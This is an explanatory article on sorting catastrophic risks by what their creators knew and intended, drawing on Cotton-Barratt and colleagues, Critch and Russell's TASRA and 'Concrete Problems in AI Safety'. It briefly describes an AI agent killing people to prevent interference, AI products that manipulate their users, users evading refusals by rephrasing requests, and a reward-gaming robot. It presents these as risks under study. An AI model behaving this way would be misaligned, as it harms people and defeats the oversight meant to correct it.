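# Unforeseen, foreseen-but-unintended and intended harms: sorting catastrophic risks by how they originate

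## The three kinds of harm and what separates them

Researchers often sort catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and runaway climate change, by how they begin. One way is to look at what the people whose activity causes the harm knew and wanted beforehand. An unforeseen harm is one they did not know could happen. A foreseen-but-unintended harm is one they knew could happen but did not want. An intended harm is one they set out to cause, as a goal or as a means to a goal. Three University of Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, used this sorting in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) because they thought that how a risk starts largely determines what society can do to prevent it. Asteroids and natural pandemics fall outside the three kinds because no one's activity causes them.

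### Harm, hazard and catastrophe

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that could threaten a large share of humanity. A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Extinction is the end of the human species, whether everyone dies at once or the survivors cannot sustain themselves.

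A global catastrophe has no agreed minimum severity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The US Congress set no numerical threshold in its 2022 legislation on the subject. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

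ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat global catastrophe and extinction as stages of one process. First something starts to do damage, then the damage grows until it is global, and in the worst case it reaches everyone. People have a chance to stop the process at each stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider knowledge and intention at the first stage, when they ask how the damage starts and why nobody prevented it.

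Deliberate harm is not always classed as a hazard. *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, includes dangerous human activities but excludes armed conflict, because humanitarian and national law deal with it separately. The three-way sorting has to cover war and terrorism as well as leaks and pollution, so it needs a broader definition of hazard than the UN's.

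### Two questions, three answers

The sorting rests on two questions about the people whose activity causes the harm. Did they know it could happen? Did they want it?

Asking whether people knew a harm could happen and whether they wanted it gives three kinds of harm. People can know and want, know and not want, or neither know nor want. The fourth combination, wanting a harm without knowing it could happen, is ruled out because people can hardly intend a harm they are unaware of. This holds only if "want" means more than "wish for". If a shopkeeper longs for his rival's death and sells him food without knowing it is poisonous, he gets the death he wished for. But the death was unforeseen, because he didn't know about the poison and didn't sell the food in order to kill. The second question is therefore better read as asking whether people acted in order to bring the harm about.

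People can intend a harm with very little knowledge of whether it will happen, though. A terrorist who gives his plot a one in a hundred chance of success still intends the deaths. He also doesn't have to intend the full scale of what follows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a harm as intended if people were trying to do widespread damage, even if they never meant to wipe out humanity, because they consider this distinction more useful for prevention.

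With intended but unforeseen harm ruled out, the other three kinds can be put in order, so the 2020 paper treats them as a spectrum from ignorance, through knowledge without intent, to intent. The paper acknowledges that knowledge and intention are, strictly speaking, separate dimensions. It also says the kinds will probably blur into each other, since people can be more or less aware of a danger, and harm can be more or less central to their aims.

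The single line is convenient, but one position on it cannot record both how likely someone thinks a harm is and how much they want it, which can vary separately. A factory owner may be certain that his fumes will kill a few neighbours and regret it, while a saboteur may want to kill the same neighbours with a device that will almost surely fail. The saboteur sits further along the line, yet the owner is far more confident that people will die. This probably does not matter much for sorting scenarios into three rough groups, but it matters more for judging how blameworthy the owner is, which is a question for the philosophy and law of intention.

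Foreseen but unintended harms are the easiest to overlook, because people often say "unintended consequences" when they mean consequences that nobody saw coming. When a doctor prescribes a strong drug, its side effects are unintended, but she knows about them and chooses to accept them because the benefit seems worth it.

### What "unforeseen" and "expected" mean

A harm is "unforeseen" if the people in charge did not anticipate it, and "unforeseeable" if no careful person in their position could have. Many foreseeable harms go unforeseen, perhaps because nobody looked for them or because the one engineer who was worried never reached the person in charge. Such a harm still counts as unforeseen in the three-way sorting, which is based on what people knew rather than what they should have known.

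Safety engineers often use the other test. The ISO/IEC guide tells standard-writers to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. Under the guide's test, a chair-maker who never thought of this has still overlooked a foreseeable misuse. A fall from the chair could therefore be unforeseen on the first test and foreseeable on the second.

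Knowledge of a danger also varies between people. A university chemist may know that a solvent is dangerous while the managers of a factory using it do not. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say such a case has many of the features of an unforeseen harm if the people doing the activity are substantially unaware of the danger, even if they have suspicions or someone else knows. That seems reasonable for prevention, since managers will not guard against a danger they have not heard of, but it leaves open how strong a suspicion must be to count as knowledge.

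The 2020 paper at one point calls the middle kind "expected but unintended". "Expected" here means only that people knew the harm was possible, not that they thought it would probably happen, so this kind can include very improbable harms.

*The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of a book by the American judge Richard Posner, describes a good example from particle physics, the controversy over a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared that collisions might create "strangelets", lumps of exotic matter that would convert everything they touched until the Earth had shrunk to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely. Physicists at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European laboratory, nonetheless estimated upper bounds on the probability, partly from the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic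 rays. CERN's bound was 1 in 500 million per year. Brookhaven's was 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions.

If the disaster had happened, it would have been a foreseen-but-unintended harm, because the physicists had described it, argued about it and gone ahead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also list high-energy physics among the areas where an unforeseen harm is most plausible. Both can be true because a collider could in principle do something that no one has thought of, which an assessment of strangelets would not cover.

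### One virus, three origins

Suppose researchers at a laboratory alter a virus to learn how it attaches to cells, and the change happens to let it spread easily between people. Nobody suspects this, so the laboratory takes no extra precautions. A technician catches the virus and takes it home, and the pandemic that follows is an unforeseen harm.

Now suppose the researchers know what they have made. They may have made it on purpose, to find out how such a virus could arise in nature. They work in sealed rooms and filter the air because they know the virus could escape, and one day a filter fails and it does. The virus and the deaths are the same as before, but this time the harm was foreseen but unintended.

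If someone instead takes a vial of the same virus from the freezer and opens it in an airport to make people ill, the harm is intended.

Once the virus is loose, doctors face much the same problem in all three stories, but different measures could have stopped it earlier. In the first story, someone would have had to discover the danger. In the second, better filters might have been enough. In the third, filters would have done little, and the laboratory would have had to keep the wrong person away from the freezer. Deciding not to make the virus at all would have prevented both the escape in the second story and the release in the third.

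The second and third stories are close to a real dispute. In 2011, research groups in the Netherlands and the United States showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both deadlier and more transmissible. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article by the astronomer and the psychologist, recounts the argument that followed. Defenders said the work would keep scientists ahead of natural mutations and give them time to prepare vaccines. Critics answered that such viruses might escape by accident or that terrorists might release them. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. Accidental escapes do happen. A serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007, which Rees and Pinker mention, began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey.

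The critics raised both dangers about the same experiments, so one piece of work can carry more than one kind of risk. A single event can also be a different kind of harm for different people involved. If a terrorist released a virus that researchers had made knowing of that danger, the terrorist would have intended the deaths, while the researchers would have foreseen that they were possible without wanting them.

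### Two earlier sortings

Rees (2003), in *Our final hour*, had already named three sources of danger in the book's subtitle: "terror, error, and environmental disaster". Terror is intended harm. Error is broader than either of the 2020 paper's two unintended kinds. For a public bet on biological disasters, Rees defined "bioerror" as something with the same effect as a terror attack that "rises from inadvertence rather than evil intent" (quoted in Ostertag, *All We Have Is Each Other*). Inadvertence covers both the laboratory that had no idea its virus was dangerous and the one whose filter failed. Environmental disaster is a different sort of category, defined by what gets damaged, whatever anyone knew. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, reviewing the book, described threats from error and terror across the nuclear, biological and environmental spheres. This is arguably neater, because it separates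 causes from the fields in which they operate.

The bet shows how hard it can be to establish a harm's origin after the fact. Rees wagered that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Natural pandemics did not count. Covid-19 far exceeded the threshold, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from animals or from a laboratory. They put off settling, and Pinker (2024) explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they eventually let a question on the forecasting site Metaculus decide. He won, but he accepts that this does not resolve the scientific question of where the virus came from.

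Rees and Pinker only had to tell a natural origin from a human one. To place a laboratory leak among the three kinds, they would also have had to find out what the staff knew about the virus, which is harder still. The sorting is easier to apply to a scenario, because its writer can stipulate what people knew and wanted, than to a disaster whose causes people have reason to hide.

Posner's 2004 chapter *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?* sorts catastrophic risks into four groups: natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes, and intentional catastrophes. Parson reports that Posner concentrated on one case from each: asteroid impacts, the strangelet disaster, global warming and bioterrorism.

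Posner draws the same line between wanted and unwanted harm as the 2020 paper. However, he divides unintended harms by the activity that causes them, not by what anyone knew. One group comes from scientific experiments and the other from what Parson calls productive human activity, such as burning fossil fuels. Global warming would stay in the second group whether or not the people burning the fuel had heard of it. By 2004 many of them had, and Posner's own informal survey of the scientific literature found the consensus view on climate change outnumbering even mild scepticism by 53 to 2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would ask whether the people burning the fuel knew of the danger, because informing people is a different task from getting those who already know to act together.

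People who sort risks disagree about whether going ahead with an action despite foreseeing its harm differs from intending that harm, how many catastrophes truly take everyone by surprise, and whether each kind of harm needs its own prevention. Some would set aside states of mind and look at incentives and weak points instead. It is also unclear whose knowledge and intention should count when an AI system does something that no person chose.

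## Sorting risks by what their creators knew and wanted

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues aim to group risks that the same policies would reduce, even if those risks have little else in common. Other researchers sort catastrophes by the systems they damage. Shahar Avin and his colleagues, for example, listed 45 critical systems that a disaster could affect. Such a list helps someone who has to protect the food supply, but it helps less with preventing disasters. An asteroid, a nuclear war and a deliberately spread crop disease could all starve people, but to prevent them a government would need astronomers, diplomats and police, respectively.

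The argument for looking at knowledge and intention instead starts from the observation that people usually notice what hurts them and stop doing it, while they copy and expand what helps them. Most harmful activities therefore end before they do much damage. If an activity goes on to kill millions, perhaps nobody knew about the harm, or people knew but their precautions failed or they could not agree to stop. It is also possible that someone wanted the harm. Once we know which of these happened, we also know roughly what was missing, whether information, better safeguards, an agreement or a way to stop an attacker. Acting at the source can also reduce many risks at once. Keeping dangerous information away from terrorists, for instance, may prevent many attacks, whatever system they meant to target.

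Owen Cotton-Barratt had reasoned this way before, as one of seven contributors to *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The brief covered synthetic biology, geoengineering, home manufacture of weapons and artificial intelligence, and advised governments to treat them as one class because sensible responses to them are often similar. Governments could scan for new dangers, encourage a safety culture like the nuclear industry's, require laboratories to buy insurance, and give scientists a way to report worries anonymously.

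That class included both terrorists and accidents, and the reporting line was meant for both. So grouping risks by shared remedies can sort them by novelty, as it did in 2014, rather than by their creators' states of mind. The 2020 version is better only if remedies differ more between ignorance, accident and malice than between new dangers and familiar ones.

### Building the grid

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first set aside natural risk. People don't cause asteroid impacts, so their habit of avoiding harmful activities gives no protection against them. Prevention starts with research. Astronomers can scan for asteroids whose paths cross the Earth's, and engineers may learn to deflect them.

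Human extinction from natural causes is probably very unlikely in any one year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. We have no such record of surviving engineered viruses, which is one reason to look more closely at human-caused risks.

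The boundary of the natural class is unclear, though, because some natural risks have partly human causes. Most recent pandemics began when a virus passed from animals to people. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover*, a 2023 paper, lists deforestation and changes in farming among the things that bring people into contact with wild animals.

Human-caused risks then divide by how many people it takes to set them off, regardless of how many they would kill. Some need only one person, a company or a military unit, while others need the population of a major power or of the whole world. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary at around 100,000 to one million people. They accept that cases near the boundary will have features of both sides, but think few plausible risks fall there. Combining the two sizes with the three states of mind gives six classes.

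| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harm | Unseen risk | Latent risk |
| Foreseen-but-unintended harm | Accident risk | Commons risk |
| Intended harm | Malicious risk | Conflict risk |

**Unseen and latent risks.** In an unseen risk, a small group does not know that its work could cause a disaster. This is most plausible with new technology, because people have had time to discover the dangers of familiar activities. In a latent risk, a great many people do not know that what they are doing could cause a disaster. The harm is probably delayed or indirect, because they would be likely to notice if it were quick and obvious. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health, and people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before they understood the effect on the climate.

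Measures against these risks have to work before anyone knows what the danger is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that institutions doing plausibly risky work adopt principles of risk management, though they decline to choose between the rival principles. They also recommend regular horizon scanning, a systematic search for unidentified dangers. People can then design countermeasures for each danger they find.

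They also recommend that organisations make sure warnings reach decision-makers, because often only some people in an organisation know about a danger. *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes*, by Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, describes industrial disasters in which workers knew that their site was dangerous but nobody dared to tell the managers who could have acted, so the managers carried on unaware of the risk. More research would not have helped them much, since their own staff already knew about the danger.

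With **accident risks**, a small group knows that a disaster is possible and has some idea of how it could happen. A fault in a warning system might start a nuclear war, or an engineered virus might escape from a laboratory despite the precautions. Because people understand the danger, they can design against it. Engineers can build failsafe systems, which fall back to a harmless state when something breaks. Operators can follow strict routines and learn from past accidents and from organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents. Governments can write good practice into law. They can also require insurance, so that a laboratory pays for the danger it creates before anything goes wrong. If these measures aren't enough, society can switch to a safer technology. General safety norms also help with unseen risks, since a well-sealed laboratory will contain even a virus that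 nobody suspected of being dangerous.

**Commons risks** arise when many people know about a harm and carry on causing it anyway. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by putting one more animal on a shared pasture, but together they ruin it. A driver who gives up her car bears the whole burden herself and makes almost no difference to the climate, so telling her about global warming may change little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose national and international cooperation, through dedicated institutions or through customs that people come to follow. One idea is to give future generations a stronger political voice. They also warn that closer ties between countries, if badly managed, can raise the chance of failures that spread through the whole system.

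**Malicious risks** arise when a small group wants to do widespread damage, usually through an extreme form of terrorism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend combating extremism and say that technical and institutional innovations may help, but they do not survey those innovations.

**Conflict risks** arise when many people cause harm deliberately, as in wars and genocides. In most wars, each side harms the other as a means to something else, such as territory or security, and some settlement would leave both better off than fighting. They fail to reach it, much as the herders fail to save their pasture, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend cooperation here as well. Cooperation suits a border war better than a genocide, in which the killing may itself be the goal and the victims may have nothing to bargain with.

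Under these prescriptions, the six classes need only about four sets of measures. Unseen and latent risks share one set, and commons and conflict risks share another, even though people intend the harm in a conflict and do not want it in a commons problem. Preventing risks in those last two classes seems to depend more on how many people are involved than on what they want.

### Who can act, and who gets the blame

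The people who create a risk usually have the most power to prevent it, but in principle almost anyone could help. Whoever pays for prevention shares the benefit with the whole world, so inadequate prevention is likely to be a commons problem itself, whatever the origin of the risk.

The Future of Humanity Institute brief roughly estimated that insuring against a technological catastrophe would be worth at least 200 billion dollars a year. It valued all future economic activity at more than 2,000 trillion dollars and assumed a one in ten chance, spread over the century, of a catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of that value. Even a large country that paid for this insurance would receive only a small part of the benefit.

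Intention also affects blame, and people avoid dangerous activities partly because they fear being held responsible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect prevention to work better if creating or hiding a catastrophic risk becomes more blameworthy. But fear of blame also gives people a reason to hide what they know. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Chernov and Sornette's *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016), which examines about 25 disasters, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

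Concealing a danger can make it worse, because the people who could respond do not hear about it. It also changes the kind of harm they face, since a danger that engineers foresaw will be unforeseen by a minister who was not told about it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that accountability has to be enforceable in practice. That seems right, but a rule that punishes people only for dangers they knew about may tempt them not to look for dangers.

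### Three layers of defence

Each stage on the way to extinction has its own layer of defence: prevention before a catastrophe starts, response while it is growing, and resilience once it is global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give every risk one label for each layer. The labels for prevention are the six classes above and natural risk.

The label for response records how the damage grows:

- A large risk does global damage before anyone can respond.
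- A leverage risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command start a nuclear war.
- A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, like an epidemic.

The label for resilience records how the catastrophe could finish off the species:

- A ubiquity risk reaches everywhere that people could live, for example as a poison throughout the atmosphere.
- A vector risk travels with people wherever they go.
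- An agency risk involves someone deliberately trying to reach everybody.
- A habitat risk ruins the environment that people depend on.
- A capability risk removes some ability that society needs in order to survive in the long run.

To cause extinction, a risk has to get through all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that it does so by some date, such as 2100, as

p = c × g × e

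Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier stages, the formula does not require the stages to be independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered virus has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that such a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of becoming global, and that a global one has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance that the virus kills everyone is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If better laboratory security halves the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1, the overall risk falls to 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Faster vaccines that halve the chance of a catastrophe becoming global would have the same effect, as would shelters that halve the chance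 of a global catastrophe killing everyone, because halving any factor halves the product.

Equal cuts in percentage points do not lower p equally. Taking four points off c lowers p to 0.0008, while taking four off g lowers it to 0.0006 and taking four off e lowers it to 0.0002. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money. A factor close to 1 is usually a poor target. If a huge asteroid hits the Earth, hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global, so the money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids and securing the food supply.

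They also advise spreading a large budget over all three layers, because each layer gets harder to improve as the cheap measures run out. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs 1 billion dollars and the second costs another 2 billion. A government with 3 billion dollars could halve c twice, bringing the risk in the example down to 1 in 4,000, or halve each factor once, bringing it down to 1 in 8,000. With only 1 billion dollars it could halve only one factor, so the advice holds only for fairly large budgets.

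The formula covers one risk at a time and leaves out the side effects of measures. Travel restrictions might lower g by slowing a pandemic but raise e by delaying research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not say how to divide money between different risks.

Harms with different origins can also combine. The deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, followed a terrorist attack on another airport. Diverted planes crowded the airfield, so pilots could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway. An attack intended to cause harm elsewhere had removed a safeguard against accidents at Tenerife.

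### Five examples

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply all three sets of labels to five ways in which humanity might die out.

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, which causes a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
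| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to prevent interference | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The virus passes from person to person and goes wherever people go. The asteroid does global damage at once, and the dust it throws up stops crops from growing.

The two nuclear wars show most clearly why origin matters. In one, a faulty warning system convinces a government that enemy missiles are coming, and its response is in fact a first strike. In the other, leaders use nuclear weapons on purpose as a conventional proxy war escalates. In both cases a few decisions release enormous destruction with the same weapons, but a more reliable warning system might prevent the first war and would do little about leaders who have decided to attack. Nuclear winter kills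 everyone after the false alarm. Some people survive the proxy war but never rebuild, and they eventually die in a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class the origin of the AI example as unseen, even though the agent kills people deliberately to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Origin depends on the people who carry out the risky activity, in this case the developers. They do not expect the system to improve itself so quickly, and they know of no learning algorithm that could behave like this. Prevention also has to happen during development, because the catastrophe has already begun once the agent starts killing. Threatening the developers with punishment would not help much if they cannot see the danger.

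The agent's purpose is classed under the endgame, as an agency risk. Unlike a virus, an agent that wants everyone dead can look for survivors and anticipate where people will hide and what they will do to stay alive.

Whether a risk counts as "unseen" depends on what the developers have heard by the time they act. Developers who knew that their system might turn on people and built it anyway would be creating an accident risk. People disagree about whether AI developers can still claim not to know, and about whether a risk's origin should include the agent's own aims.

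### Where the lines blur

Awareness comes in degrees, as climate change shows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the failure to act together on global warming as a commons risk, because people know that their emissions do damage. They say that there could also be a latent risk today, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected, in which case the same emissions could cause a catastrophic shift. Emissions from the same power stations and cars therefore belong to two classes, depending on how much damage is being considered. An agreement to cut emissions would reduce both risks.

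Intention comes in degrees too. A terrorist may want as many deaths as possible, while a general who bombs a port wants to win a war and would probably accept a surrender instead. Both intend harm, so both belong in the bottom row of the grid, but an offer of terms is more likely to stop the general.

Attackers who want widespread damage but not extinction also belong in the bottom row. Whether attackers want extinction matters more in the endgame, when those who do may search for survivors whom others would leave alone.

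Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for policies that would reduce a whole class of risks if governments carried them out. A bigger gap, which they acknowledge, is that their classification does not address how to get governments to do so. Those efforts may fail because each country waits for the others to pay, a problem for which they refer to work by Avin and colleagues. The gap is most awkward for commons risks, where the failure to cooperate is the whole problem and the advice to foster cooperation comes close to restating it.

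### A decision tree for AI

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) ask similar questions about AI alone. They consider harms that affect a whole society, including human extinction and lesser harms such as widespread misinformation or mental illness. They sort these harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

Critch and Russell take their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with a series of questions. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, no failure can fall outside the tree. Critch and Russell admit that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be complete but useless. A good tree should also help people find new risks or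 ways to intervene.

The first question is whether one group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the AI. If no group is, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage that time.

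Critch and Russell also describe a harm that no single company could have prevented. Companies automate their management one after another, because those that keep human managers cannot compete. Eventually a group of fully automated mining, building, freight and manufacturing firms can keep going by trading only with each other. They gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and by the time people agree that this is happening, they depend on the firms too much to switch them off easily. Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms as food and drugs are regulated, and setting up an institution to monitor how automated systems interact across the world.

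If one group is accountable, the next question is whether it expected the AI to have a major impact on society. If it did not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one story, a chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a six-month trial, and eventually more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. Whole groups of friends hear this at the same time and decide together to leave their jobs or colleges. The developers had not recruited groups of friends for the trial, so they had no chance to see this effect.

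For harms like this, Critch and Russell recommend professional standards and AI systems that can predict and limit their own impact. They also want systems to account for how many copies are running, because a suggestion to spend a lunch break in Central Park may be good advice for one person but not when a million copies give it to a million people.

A harm is Type 3, "worse than expected", if the AI's creators expected it to have a major, good impact and did not think it posed a substantial risk. The example is a fictional email assistant that learns from how often people send the replies it suggests. People rely on it more when it makes them nervous, so it learns to warn them that their friends might take offence. After some years, a large part of the population is anxious and distrustful. The company had measured how much people used the product but never asked how it made them feel.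 Critch and Russell suggest, among other things, building systems that start out uncertain about what their users want and learn it from the users' behaviour. They add that protecting society as a whole is much harder than serving one user.

In Type 4, "willful indifference", the creators expect their AI to pose a substantial risk and do not intend the harm, but go ahead for another goal, such as profit. In the story, a company's automated testing system discovers that the company gains users when its users create problems for each other. Some employees complain, but the time never seems right to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can work out what the system is doing. Critch and Russell call for binding industry standards, continual checks on how products affect people, and AI systems that auditors can understand.

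The remaining two types are intended harms. Type 5 is criminal weaponization, such as turning a delivery drone into a bomber. One proposed defence is to scramble a program's code so thoroughly that criminals cannot remove its safety checks. Type 6 is weaponization by states. Here Critch and Russell hope AI might help governments negotiate peace treaties or share control of powerful systems, though they concede this may be a long shot.

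### Comparing the tree with the grid

"Bigger than expected" and "worse than expected" look like unforeseen harm, and "willful indifference" looks like foreseen-but-unintended harm. The match is only rough, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask whether people knew a harm could happen, while Critch and Russell ask what they expected. For example, a company might put the chance of its product causing a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and take every precaution. If the disaster happened, it would be an accident on the grid, because the company had foreseen it. On the tree it would be "worse than expected", because the company did not consider the risk substantial. Critch and Russell also give a lab leak as an example of "bigger than expected", although people who work in sealed rooms surely know that leaks are possible.

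"Willful indifference" also misdescribes some of the people it covers. Suppose a laboratory believes that its AI is dangerous and spends heavily on safeguards, but builds it anyway for fear that a careless rival will get there first. It expected a substantial risk and did not intend the harm, so it belongs to Type 4, like the company that ignored its own staff. Audits and penalties might give that company a reason to care, but the laboratory already cares and would be helped more by better safeguards or an agreement with its rival.

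Still, the tree highlights whether people took a danger seriously once they knew about it, which the grid leaves out. Apart from insurance and legal rules, most of the accident measures that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list will work only if people want to avoid accidents.

A harm can also move from one type to another as people learn more. In its early years, the company with the email assistant does not know that it is harming its users. If employees then report the problem and managers do nothing, the harm becomes one of indifference, even though the software has not changed. Critch and Russell say that indifference makes all the unintended harms more likely, because even employees who spot a problem may struggle to change a profitable strategy.

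Type 1 overlaps with the "many people" column of the grid, but it depends on whether anyone is in charge, regardless of how many people are involved. Even a few trading firms could cause a Type 1 harm such as a flash crash. Critch and Russell also do not distinguish Type 1 harms by what the people behind them knew. In the story of the automated companies, nobody sees the danger at first, so it begins as something like a latent risk. It becomes a commons risk later, when people understand the danger but cannot agree when or how to stop.

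The order of the questions can also matter. Someone who writes a computer virus to damage a few machines and accidentally shuts down hospitals around the world did not expect a major impact, so the case falls under Type 2 before anyone asks what he intended.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort first by intent instead. They consider only scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans. If an intent to kill lay behind the deaths, they count the whole event as intentional, even if the killers meant only some of the victims to die. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. They then divide intentional cases by who held the intent: a state, some other institution, individuals or the AI itself. Under this scheme, the AI agent that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class as unseen would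 count as an intentional killer. Critch and Tsimerman put all unintentional cases in a single category, whether people had no idea of the danger or knew about it and carried on.

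## Splitting risks into accidents and misuse

Critch and Tsimerman put every unintentional death in one category, which leaves only the distinction between harms that someone intended and harms that nobody did. In AI, people usually call the first kind misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, and the second kind accidents. "Accident" is broader here than in the 2020 grid because it also covers harms that nobody foresaw.

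The split therefore throws away what people knew. The best argument for doing so is that attackers adapt to defences and accidents do not.

### Why attackers are different

A hypothetical chemical store has two entrances, both used by lorries. Each entrance has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of a crash that causes a leak, so the chance of at least one such crash in a year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or 3.96 per cent. Sealing one entrance roughly halves that chance, to 2 per cent.

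If a thief could get in equally easily by either entrance, sealing one halves the risk of a crash but makes the owner no safer from theft, because the thief will use the other.

In practice, one entrance is usually easier to break into than another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a thief tries, and that he would succeed half the time at the front but a tenth of the time at the back. A well-informed thief chooses the front, so the yearly chance of a theft is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. Sealing the back would not change that chance, but sealing the front would leave him with the harder entrance.

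| | Yearly chance of a crash | Yearly chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Both entrances open | 3.96% | 5% |
| Back sealed | 2% | 5% |
| Front sealed | 2% | 1% |

The same pattern holds for any number of entrances. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of a crash at each one, and all of them are small, then

crash risk ≈ p₁ + p₂ + …

If a is the chance that a thief tries, and s₁, s₂ and so on are his chances of success at each entrance, then

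theft risk = a × the largest of s₁, s₂, …

Any repair that lowers one of the p's makes a crash less likely, so the owner can start with the cheapest. But a thief will use the easiest entrance, so securing any other entrance first wastes money.

Engineers draw a similar line between safety, or protection against accidental failures, and security, or protection against people who look for weaknesses. Safety engineers can learn a lot from past failures, because a valve that has stuck once in every thousand uses will probably keep sticking at that rate. Past burglaries are a poorer guide to future ones, because burglars change their methods when they hear about a new lock. The two aims can also conflict, since a fire door that opens easily to help people escape may also help a thief.

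AI developers face the same problem with people who want dangerous information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become harder to trick AI systems into giving harmful answers, but that users still sometimes manage it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Someone who came to a dangerous question by chance would probably stop at the first refusal, while someone who wants the answer has a reason to try another wording.

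The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some attackers act on impulse and give up when they find a locked door. Accidents can also shift from one entrance to another, because drivers adapt to a closure even though they don't want to crash. If all the lorries that used the sealed entrance now queue at the open one, the doubled traffic may double the crashes there and return the owner's risk to about 4 per cent.

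### Accidents in machine learning

In a 1984 afterword to a novel by Vernor Vinge, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, worried that machines would carry out our wishes in ways we did not foresee. He warned that the more freedom we give these machines to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned this worry into a list of research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics but left it to others and concentrated on accidents. They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. They preferred to discuss practical problems with current methods because they thought talk of superintelligent machines easily became speculative.

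"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective. She may know the right objective, but checking it often would take too much time or money. Or the objective may be right, but the system makes bad decisions because it learned from too little data or the wrong data.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Designers train such a robot by giving it a reward, a score that training pushes it to increase. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. It might also put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop. Habits that were harmless in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

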